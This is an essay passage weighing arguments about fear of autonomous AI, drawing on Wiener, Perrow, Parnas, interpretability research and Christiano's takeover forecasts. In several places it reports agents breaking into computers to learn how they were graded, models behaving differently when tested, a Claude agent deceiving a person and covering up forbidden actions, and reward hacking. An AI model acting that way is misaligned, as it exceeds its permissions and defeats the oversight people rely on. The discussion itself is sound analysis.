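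This may be right about the word "rogue", but it gives little reason to be less afraid. A system that cannot question its instructions could still do great damage by breaking into computers, and Archer and Suhendra agree that real risks remain. The ability to reflect would not make a machine safe either, since people can reflect on a plan, understand that it will hurt others, and still carry it out.

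### Narayanan and Kapoor's position

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the habit of treating AI as a separate species. This makes them easy to mistake for people who think the fear rests on a misunderstanding of machines, but they use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that the word doesn't mean "mundane or predictable".

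Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society slowly because people and organisations change slowly, but they still take its dangers seriously. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call for urgent work on controlling agents and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. Ng's wording, by contrast, has barely changed in three years, according to Constantin. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says he thinks his framework is correct unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research.

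In November the two restated their position with Rishi Bommasani when they announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They hold that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, including alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. They call society's resilience the most neglected of these defences.

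Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and includes many heads of AI companies as well as some of the industry's strongest critics. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants to fit the technology to them. Their criticism that the first group ignores organisations and regulation is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint about skipped steps. But they do not say that people who fear AI are confused about what it is, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' research papers.

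### How well the premises hold

People still choose where a system runs and what permissions it has. The best recent evidence for this is the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that known methods of control would have prevented it. Anyone who thinks only about the agents will overlook that the break-in happened partly because people did not use those methods.

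The claim that people misunderstand "autonomy" has less evidence. Johnson and Verdicchio assert that non-experts understand the word as it applies to humans, but they cite no survey or experiment. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose which worried them more, a larger share picked humans using AI for harm than autonomous agents. Many people, then, already focus on the humans who use AI.

A harder problem is that the argument relies on software that someone can inspect. Johnson and Verdicchio say that if the Roomba's code contained no operation for computing the square root of 2, an inspector could be sure that it would never compute one. That works for a written program but not for a trained network, whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. They accept that an instruction may get into a robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning", but they treat this as a small variation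 on programming. It matters a great deal if the aim is to reassure people, because the limits the program is supposed to set are no longer written anywhere a person can check.

Hardware also limits machines less than it used to. A Roomba's wheels can do little except roll, and the Twitter bot could only tweet. An AI agent with a web browser and permission to run programs can do a much wider range of things. Someone who gives it those tools to write a report also gives it most of what it would need to attack a website, and may not realize it.

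The same incident makes Omohundro's robot look less fanciful. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the agents broke into computers to find out how they were being graded. Like the robot, they did this as a means to a harmless task. This doesn't show that they had interests of their own, let alone that they would kill to protect themselves. But at least this part of the behaviour Omohundro described did not require the radically different kind of computing that Johnson and Verdicchio thought it would.

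Agents also work for longer without help. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The person who starts such a task chooses the agent's goal and permissions but may see none of the thousands of steps it takes. Johnson and Verdicchio foresaw that human decisions would become more distant from what machines do, but argued that they would still be part of the process. That is true, but those earlier decisions can't stop a mistake that the agent makes later while nobody is watching.

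The premise about development is easier to defend, partly because it is modest. It denies that computing alone makes any future inevitable, but leaves open whether competition might push companies or armies towards a machine that none of them would have chosen on their own. Johnson and Verdicchio are also modest about the far future, writing in *Reframing AI Discourse* that the possibility of the new kinds of computing such machines would need is "neither probable nor improbable, but simply unknown". If so, a person who fears such a machine may be guessing, but hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything.

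Johnson and Verdicchio have a good reply to much of this, which is that training and deployment are human acts. People chose the spam filter's sample of messages, labelled them, set the threshold and switched the filter on, so they are answerable if the night nurse loses her mail, even though nobody chose the filter's weight for night-time. Johnson and Verdicchio make the same point about a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and knocks over a child. Its designers could have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles, and in any case releasing a robot that can hurt people is a human act.

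The reply works as an account of responsibility, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop fearing the machine, because people can be responsible for something they can neither predict nor control. The owner of a large dog is to blame if it bites, but a neighbour can fear the dog without misunderstanding who is responsible for it.

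## The view that the fear responds to a real danger

A neighbour has reason to fear a large dog partly because it can bite before its owner reacts. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a similar point about computers in 1960. His argument does not depend on the machine having a will of its own, so most of what Johnson and Verdicchio say about autonomy does not refute it.

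### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can only put out what someone has put in. People who believed this concluded that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program written by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel. Samuel had given it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of things that might matter in the game, but had not told it how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad. The program found the weights by playing, much as the spam filter finds its weights from labelled messages. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of play, it could beat the person who wrote it.

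Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine sooner or later, but he worried that they might understand it too late to prevent harm. He could explain, for example, why checkers programs were clumsy at the end of a game. They used one strategy throughout, and it suited a crowded board better than an empty one. Finding that out late only means losing a few games, but a driver who works out too late what the car is doing may already have hit a wall.

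An off switch is little help to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no information about where their legs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory works as programmed, but its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

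Wiener also thought it likely that learning machines would one day control the launch of nuclear weapons in a war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the scoring in the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. The film *WarGames* used nearly the same idea 23 years later.

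Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks the checkers program wants to win, but it does not address the bottle factory example, in which the owner is ruined even though every intention is the owner's. The surprises also come from subsidiary intentions. Samuel wrote the procedure that set the weights, but he did not know what the weights would be, and the programmer of a much more capable machine may not know what steps it will take toward a harmless goal.

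Wiener went further in one passage, and on that point Samuel has the stronger argument. Wiener wrote that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but could not have both. He thought that, for the same reason, machines came closer to dominating people as they improved. But a slave has interests before anyone enslaves him, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program acquires interests.

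Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He still held that view in his comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, where Samuel (1981) described the later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears as largely unjustified. By then, two decades of mostly helpful computers supported his view. But hardly anyone in that time had put a learning program in charge of something fast and irreversible, which was the case that worried Wiener.

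### Perrow and the accident at Three Mile Island

People can also fail to understand a machine in time when it has learned nothing. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have two properties that together make serious accidents unavoidable in the long run. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, where each event quickly sets off the next and leaves no time to stop and think.

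A system that is complex or tightly coupled, but not both, is manageable. A university is complex, but its staff can take a month to sort out a baffling clash between two departments' rules. When a dam breaks, events follow quickly because it is tightly coupled, but everyone knows what is happening. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

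The accident began with workers clearing a blocked filter in the plumbing that carried water to the steam generators, which removed heat from the reactor. The main water pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance, and a repair tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this. With no water to remove the heat, pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

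When the control-room light for the relief valve went out, it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought the valve had closed. Emergency cooling then came on, and steam pushed the water up where one gauge measured it, so the system appeared to be filling. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling, so they cut the flow. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half of the core melted.

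Each of these failures was small, and the plant had a safeguard against most of them. The operators could not cope with the combination, because they could not make it out from their instruments in time. Perrow thought that most of what they did was reasonable given the gauges, which they had to believe, though many people blamed them. He was also pessimistic about the usual remedy of adding safety devices. The valve that stuck was one, and each new device is another part that can interact with the rest.

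Perrow's critics also have a point. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which look complex and tightly coupled but run for years with few disasters. Perrow could reply that "unavoidable" does not mean "frequent", but then it is hard to say what record would prove him wrong. It is safer to conclude that organisations can run such systems well if they train constantly and have long experience of the particular machine.

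A group of AI agents that act on one another's outputs within seconds closely fits Perrow's description of a dangerous system, and few organisations have long experience of running one. An accident in such a group would also be harder to explain than the one at Three Mile Island, where investigators could take the valve apart and work out what had happened. When one of the parts is a trained network, investigators may recover every message it sent and still not know why it sent them.

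### Parnas and the software that nobody could rehearse

In March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting project, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software running on a network of computers to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined a panel advising the project and resigned on 28 June 1985. He thought nobody would ever have grounds to trust the software, though he did not object to weapons research.

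*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds at ten tonnes and at twenty, an engineer can be confident that it will hold at fifteen, because a small change in the load makes a small change in how the bridge bends. But one changed input can send a program down a completely different path, so a program that works for inputs of ten and twenty may still fail at fifteen, and there are far too many possible states to test them all.

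Everyday software works anyway because people fix it as they go. Parnas explained that companies release a program when the rate at which testers find new errors has dropped to a level managers will accept, and that users find many of the rest. Military software was also fixed after it was deployed. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam the trucks that carried the computers had debugging notes on their walls.

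A missile defence network could not have been tested realistically, because nobody can stage a nuclear attack as a test. The enemy would choose the decoys and destroy some of the network's sensors and computers, so the programmers could not know what the system would face or how much of it would still be working. The battle would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. Parnas wrote that "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

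Parnas did not expect AI to help either. The AI programs of the time often consisted of rules of thumb taken from human experts, and programmers added another rule whenever they met a case that the existing rules did not cover. He distrusted such programs even more than ordinary badly organised ones, because their behaviour was "poorly understood and hard to predict".

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, and programs far larger than the few hundred lines Parnas had seen proved correct can now be verified mathematically. But a proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires. Better proofs do not solve the problem Parnas had already pointed out, that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for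 a defense against an attack whose details the enemy would choose.

Parnas feared that the defence would fail, and that a government might meanwhile rely on it. His argument doesn't involve a machine with plans of its own. People would have written every line of the software he had in mind, and it would have been opaque only because it was enormous and nobody could try it out.

### How far testing can go without understanding

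Makers of trained networks can usually run millions of tests, an advantage Parnas lacked. But testing can still miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million requests, at random. The chance that 3,000 tests all go well is 0.999999 to the power of 3,000, or about 99.7%. The tests would almost certainly miss the problem, and a service that handles a million requests a day would then have about one disaster a day.

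The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe, said in November that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If Christiano is right, a million good test results may be only weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

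Understanding the model would offer a way round both problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that the Alignment Research Center hopes to work out the chance of a disastrous output from the structure that training has put into a model, without having to wait for an example. Engineers do something similar when they calculate the load at which a bridge would collapse. This is still a research plan, because nobody can yet do it for a large model. Until someone can, people who can't see why a model works will have to learn about its failures after they happen.

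### What the makers of AI can and cannot see

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared training a model to growing a plant, because people choose the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and thought outsiders were right to be alarmed by it. He argued that many of the risks of AI come from it, because developers who don't understand how a model works cannot rule out behaviour they never intended.

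Amodei sells the product he is warning about, and he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. Even so, this is an odd admission for a manufacturer to make. He also described research results. Researchers had traced how a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal representation of Dallas activates one of Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. They had found more than 30 million concepts represented in one medium-sized model, though Amodei suspected that even a small model might contain a billion. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

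His company, Anthropic, has since changed its interpretability team's priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team used to aim for a full account of how models work, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on safety research that should produce results within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are working better, and Anthropic uses them to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

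Part of the reason for the hurry is that an easier method, reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, may be getting worse. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful could degrade.

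Researchers have had more success understanding smaller parts of the networks. Amodei recalled that when Anthropic's researchers first looked inside language models, most single neurons (the units that make up a network) seemed to be "an incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts. The researchers then found combinations of neurons that matched much clearer concepts, such as hesitation, or kinds of music that express discontent. They could also strengthen or weaken a concept. When they strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge concept, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

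People can therefore read some of what is inside a large model, but they can know what the parts stand for without knowing why the whole behaves as it does. Even in the toy spam filter, where every input had a name, the weight for night-time remained unexplained. People most want to know how a large model's parts will combine in a situation that nobody has tried.

### Medicines and other people's minds

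The obvious objection is that people safely rely on many things they cannot explain. Doctors have used anaesthetics since the 1840s and still do not fully understand how they cause unconsciousness. Millions of people had taken aspirin for decades before John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971. Passengers also ride buses without being able to inspect the driver's brain. On this view, Amodei is wrong to call the situation unprecedented. He mentions economies and human brains in his own footnotes as things people understand in principle but not in detail.

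The objection succeeds against the view that incomprehension is frightening in itself. But the anaesthetic is acceptable because of what else is known about it. Doctors know from a very large number of operations how often it goes wrong and at what doses, an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout, and the drug that worked last year is the same substance this year. A bad reaction in one patient also does not cause one in another.

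The bus driver has a licence and a record, and passengers have spent their lives learning what tired, angry or careless people are like. The harm a driver can do is also limited, because she controls only one bus and it can only go so fast.

Companies replace AI models every few months, and a record of one model's behavior may not carry over to the next. Many copies of the same model run at once, so they all share any flaw. An agent is limited only by the permissions people have given it, which are often broad.

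Medicine also shows what can happen before a drug has a track record. In the late 1950s, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women as a safe sedative, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs before anyone linked the malformations to the drug. Even a trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that strikes one in 10,000, just as 3,000 tests of a model will probably miss a failure that rare. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

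Not understanding an AI system is a good reason to worry about it only if the system is new, fast, widely copied or powerful enough to do something irreversible. A small network that has read the handwriting on cheques for ten years, with a clerk to check the doubtful ones, has a track record and can do little damage. Its owner has no more reason to fear it than to fear aspirin, although both may be equally hard to understand. An autonomous weapon can meet all four conditions, which is one reason some proposed rules require such weapons to be predictable.

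### From unforeseen failures to machines with aims

Some of the best-known researchers in the field fear an AI takeover, which would be much worse than an unforeseen disaster. Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this definition.

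Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, but he was hardly promoting its business, since he also said that AI companies should immediately stop some of their research on algorithms. Henry (2026) reports in *Whatever the Odds* that Christiano ended his second lecture by telling the audience that a takeover was plausible enough to prepare for, whether they put the chance at 5%, 50% or 90%.

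Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate after whom the lectures are named, warned at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. He said nature offers few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and he compared human supervisors to a five-year-old in charge of a very tough adult. He also said there was still a good chance of managing the risks, which Henry reports but most headlines left out.

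Many AI researchers take the danger seriously. Henry cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics complained that the questions encouraged alarm. Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts were more cautious in the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving at some of them, such as working without supervision. They also noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million over a century and Hubinger's of 10% within a decade differ by a factor of a million, which is a sign of how little anyone can check such estimates.

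Christiano expects a takeover because of how models are trained. Developers reward a model for answers that score well, and models are learning to score well without helping people. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano illustrated this with a case from earlier in the year, in which a Claude agent deceived a person who stood between it and its task. A more capable model might learn to pursue something its makers never intended, behave well whenever it recognised a test, and cause trouble once it had enough access to succeed. Its makers might release it without knowing its aims, because nobody can read them from its weights.

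In this argument, opacity explains why people might fail to notice a model with bad aims, but not where the aims would come from. The explanation for the aims is a separate claim about training, which could be true or false however well people understood the system. Amodei acknowledged in April 2025 that the evidence for this claim was weak. He described the case for expecting models to seek power as "vague theoretical arguments" that some people find compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions.

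There is now more evidence of the danger. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Much of this looks like Wiener's factory, where a machine pursues the purpose it was given in a way that nobody wanted. Wiener advised people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A high score is such an imitation of being helpful, and an agent that pursues one by deceiving people could do enormous harm, and might even become impossible to stop, even if its training had rewarded every aim it had.

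Hinton's comparison has a different gap. The child can't control the tough adult partly because the adult already wants things. Hinton himself stressed that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want. By the same reasoning, it is different from wanting to be in charge, so we need some further reason to expect an intelligent system to want that. The usual reason is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek it as a means. This argument is serious, but it concerns goals and would apply equally to a machine whose every step people could read.

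The case for fearing unforeseen failures is much stronger than the case for fearing machines with aims of their own. Wiener, Perrow and Parnas reached it by considering different machines, two of which did not learn, and it needs no exotic assumptions. The case for fearing machines with their own aims depends on how training shapes them, which people are only beginning to find out. Opacity makes that case harder to prove or disprove. Henry quotes Nanda as saying that interpretability may well demonstrate that a model has bad aims, but that failing to find any "tells us little". People who are sure that the models are harmless therefore know no more about what is inside them than people who are sure that they are harmful.

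## The view that the story of autonomous machines shields the people behind them

People build, sell and buy the models that nobody can fully explain, and people decide where to use them. Some critics think that talk of autonomous machines makes these people easy to overlook, and that this often suits them. Johnson and Verdicchio treated sociotechnical blindness mainly as a mistake, but these critics also ask who gains from it. According to *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024), hype lets AI promoters claim to have built something very powerful "over which they have no responsibility or control".

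### Losing control without a revolt

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked why modern thinkers keep returning to the idea of technology out of control. He thought people lose control in mundane ways, such as through habit, and did not expect machines to rebel. Most inventions exist to provide something without further effort, so people use electricity without thinking about the grid. Winner called technology a "license to forget". In a later essay, he compared people to sleepwalkers who rebuild the conditions of their lives without reflecting on it.

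Dependence then makes it hard to change course. Cars need roads, fuel and traffic control, as The Society Pages explains in a discussion of Winner, so a society that wants cars has to maintain all three. People also adjust their aims to suit their equipment, which Winner called "reverse adaptation", according to Mars Hill Audio. For example, a school that buys a machine for marking multiple-choice tests may start teaching what the machine can mark, although nobody there decided that essays were unimportant.

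Large institutions make it hard to find anyone to blame. Winner's example was Lieutenant William Calley, whom the US Army tried for the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley's defence described him as a mere cipher in a vast military machine, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field. Winner observed that being close to the killing and being far from it both served as excuses, which left everyone safe "except the victims". In fact, a court martial convicted Calley, but the courts convicted nobody else, so his superiors' excuse worked better than his.

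Winner expected computers to make this worse. He quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's reply to Samuel's argument that a machine only does what people instruct it to do. Minsky pointed out that a programmer can set up a program that changes in ways he cannot foresee, and concluded that the programmer does not deserve "full responsibility and credit" for what follows. Winner thought Minsky had pleasant surprises in mind, such as brilliant games of checkers, but a programmer whose program turned out to be lethal would have the same excuse.

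Winner saw an early version of this problem in the American air war in Indochina. He quoted a study in which an operator sat in an air-conditioned trailer, hundreds of miles from the battle, and judged signals from sensors on the ground. A seismic sensor could not distinguish a truck full of arms from a school bus. The study also cited a retired general who had noticed during war games that officers whose weapons killed from far away were much more willing to use enormous firepower. This is weak evidence, and Winner admitted that he knew of no rigorous research on the question.

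He also thought that filmmakers had spoiled *Frankenstein*, the most famous story about a dangerous creation. In the typical film, as he retells it, an assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake and the creature is violent from the start. In Mary Shelley's novel, the creature wakes up harmless and takes revenge only after Victor Frankenstein has run out of the laboratory and made no arrangements to look after it. The films have moved the fault from Frankenstein to the creature.

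But Winner also wrote that in some complex systems the faith that "man controls technology" is the irrational belief. He therefore supports the critics only in part. Talk of runaway technology can hide the people responsible, but those people may also have lost control.

### Too mysterious to explain, too accurate to doubt

Programmers who cannot foresee what their programs will do, like the one Minsky described, are now common at AI companies. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) use the title phrase for the way people talk about such work. The talk is "enchanted" because it presents deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as magical and beyond present science. It is "determinism" because it presents the results as accurate, even when they concern someone's character or identity.

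The two halves protect the makers from different complaints. If someone doubts a result, the makers can point to the accuracy figures, and if someone asks for the reasons behind it, they can say that nobody knows them. Campolo and Crawford write that when something goes wrong, the makers can ask "how could we have known?"

Campolo and Crawford give the example of AlphaGo, the program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played a move that astonished experts, and a Wired reporter called the move beautiful and wrote of machines having "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford object that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on a huge scale, after training on a massive set of earlier games. They overstate this by adding that it analysed every possible move, because Go has far too many for that. Calling the process "optimisation"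 also doesn't explain why the move was good, just as the spam filter's arithmetic doesn't explain why messages sent at night are suspicious.

Much of the enchanted talk they collect comes from researchers, and some of it is true. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning "a kind of magic" while explaining that nobody really knew why it worked so well. An honest statement like this shields people from responsibility only when someone concludes that they don't have to answer for a result because nobody can explain it. In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) extend the argument to law and describe claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal and moral responsibility.

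Academics can also strengthen the impression that algorithms (procedures that a computer follows) are powerful, even when they mean to criticise it. *Governing Algorithms* (Ziewitz, 2016) describes an "algorithmic drama" in two acts. In the first, writers introduce algorithms as powerful actors that run search engines, markets and welfare offices. They write that algorithms "adjudicate" or "make mistakes". In the second, the writers find that they cannot see how the algorithms work, and take this as a further sign of power. Ziewitz recalls that after two days of talks at a conference on the subject, a young man asked what an algorithm actually was, and writes that the best answer the drama allows is "we don't know, but it surely is very powerful".

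That inference is bad, because the network that reads cheques is also opaque but has very little power. Ziewitz suggests that scholars go beyond debunking the drama and study what people do with the word "algorithm" in particular situations, such as when an official uses it to end an argument.

### One decision described twice

Campolo and Crawford's most disturbing example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who built a classifier that guessed from a photograph whether someone was gay. If police in a country where homosexuality is a crime copied the method and arrested a man because of his passport photograph, a newspaper might report that an AI with superhuman accuracy had identified him as gay, and that experts could not say what it had seen in his face.

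The arrest can also be described as a series of human decisions. Wang and Kosinski collected photographs from an American dating website and relied on how users described their own sexuality. They extracted the faces with commercial software and paid online workers to check each person's sex and race. They kept only white faces and allowed for only two sexes. They then used an existing network to turn each face into 4,096 numbers, and a standard statistical method to sort the faces into two groups. The classifier was right about 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. The human judges, who were also online workers the researchers had recruited, were right 61% and 54% of the time, so "superhuman" means more accurate than those workers.

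People in the imaginary country made the remaining decisions. Its parliament made homosexuality a crime, a minister ordered the software, and a police chief ran it on every man with a passport. The chief's decision does a lot of harm even if the software works as advertised. Suppose it is right about 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men, and that 50 men in every 1,000 are gay. It will pick out about 41 of the 50 gay men and about 181 of the 950 straight men. More than four-fifths of the men it picks out will be straight, which the chief could have worked out on paper beforehand.

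The newspaper's version leaves no person to question. It also makes a more accurate machine seem like the solution, but that would only help the police persecute gay men more efficiently. People who accept this version may be as frightened as they should be, but they are wrong about what makes the system dangerous. The second version points to a law that parliament could repeal and an order that the minister could cancel. It also lets people ask Wang and Kosinski why they did the study. Their answer was that governments and companies already seemed to be using similar tools, and that gay people and policymakers needed to know.

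Still, the list of decisions does not explain why the software chose this man, because nobody can read a reason from the 4,096 numbers. The list can also give the people on it a new excuse. The researchers can say they only published a warning, the minister that he relied on experts, and the arresting officer that he followed orders, much as Calley and his superiors did. To hold anyone responsible, people also need to know who had the power to stop the arrest and what that person knew at the time.

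### Weapons as signals

Governments have their own reasons to make machines sound autonomous. A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy believes in it, and the enemy cannot inspect a secret weapon. In the introduction to their collection, Bächle and Bareis argue that states praise their AI weapons partly as psychological warfare, to discourage rivals and claim a place in the world order. States also keep most of the development secret, which leaves room for rumour. Bächle and Bareis compare the resulting fascination to the spectacle around the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

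The names that armed forces choose can add to the effect. Israel's armed forces use the name Habsora, "the gospel", for one of their decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. The name suggests a source of truth that an officer would be foolish to doubt. But some names are only affectionate. American sailors nicknamed the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, R2-D2 because it looks like the small robot in *Star Wars*.

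Exaggeration can also help a government that wants to avoid rules. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, the German delegation called the ability to learn and develop self-awareness an "indispensable attribute" of an autonomous system. The Chinese delegation counted a weapon as autonomous only if nobody could switch it off once it had started. Bächle and Bareis call both conditions absurd. A ban using either definition would cover the machines in the films but leave out nearly everything armies were developing, such as a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch.

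Bächle and Bareis blame confused terms and deliberate vagueness for part of the deadlock in those talks. It is harder to show that either delegation chose its definition to protect its own weapons, since diplomats can also be confused about autonomy. A state's interest in boasting doesn't prove that a particular weapon is weak, and a rival who believes the boast may build a real weapon in response.

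### Jack Clark and David Sacks

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger in a similar way, and in October 2025 the White House made this accusation in response to a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled being afraid of shapes in his bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. He said that with AI, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

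Clark's wording is a clear example of enchanted language, but he also gave reasons for his fear. In 2016 he and Amodei described a program that they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive its boat in circles, hitting the same high-scoring target and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark saw no real difference between this program and a language model that pursues a score which only roughly matches being helpful. He added that he was afraid whether or not the models were truly self-aware, because something complicated was happening inside them that nobody could fully explain or predict.

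David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He also argued more broadly that a patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation and might make the United States lose its race with China (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

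The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei published a statement disputing what he called inaccurate claims about the company's policies. He said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance about encouraging helpful uses of AI, such as in medicine, while minimising harmful ones. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his firm had invested in it.

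Some facts supported Sacks. Anthropic had opposed a proposal to block state regulation of AI for ten years, and it was the only major AI company to support SB 53, a California AI law. Clark had also told his audience that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But Nolan explains that SB 53 requires more openness from the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, so the law is not well suited to burdening Anthropic's smaller rivals.

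Clark's proposals also count against the idea of a shield. He urged the public to force companies like his to publish what they know about jobs, users' mental health and models that behave in ways nobody intended. A company that has publicly said it cannot predict what its product will do will also find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Fear could still be good for an AI company's business. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier passage in which Clark imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds, and that Ford considered this "a long-term research challenge". Ford would presumably lose customers, but an AI company might gain some from a similar warning, because a buyer or an investor could take the danger as proof that the product is powerful. Neither Clark nor Sacks offered figures showing whether the warnings earned Anthropic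 more than they cost it.

### How well the shield works

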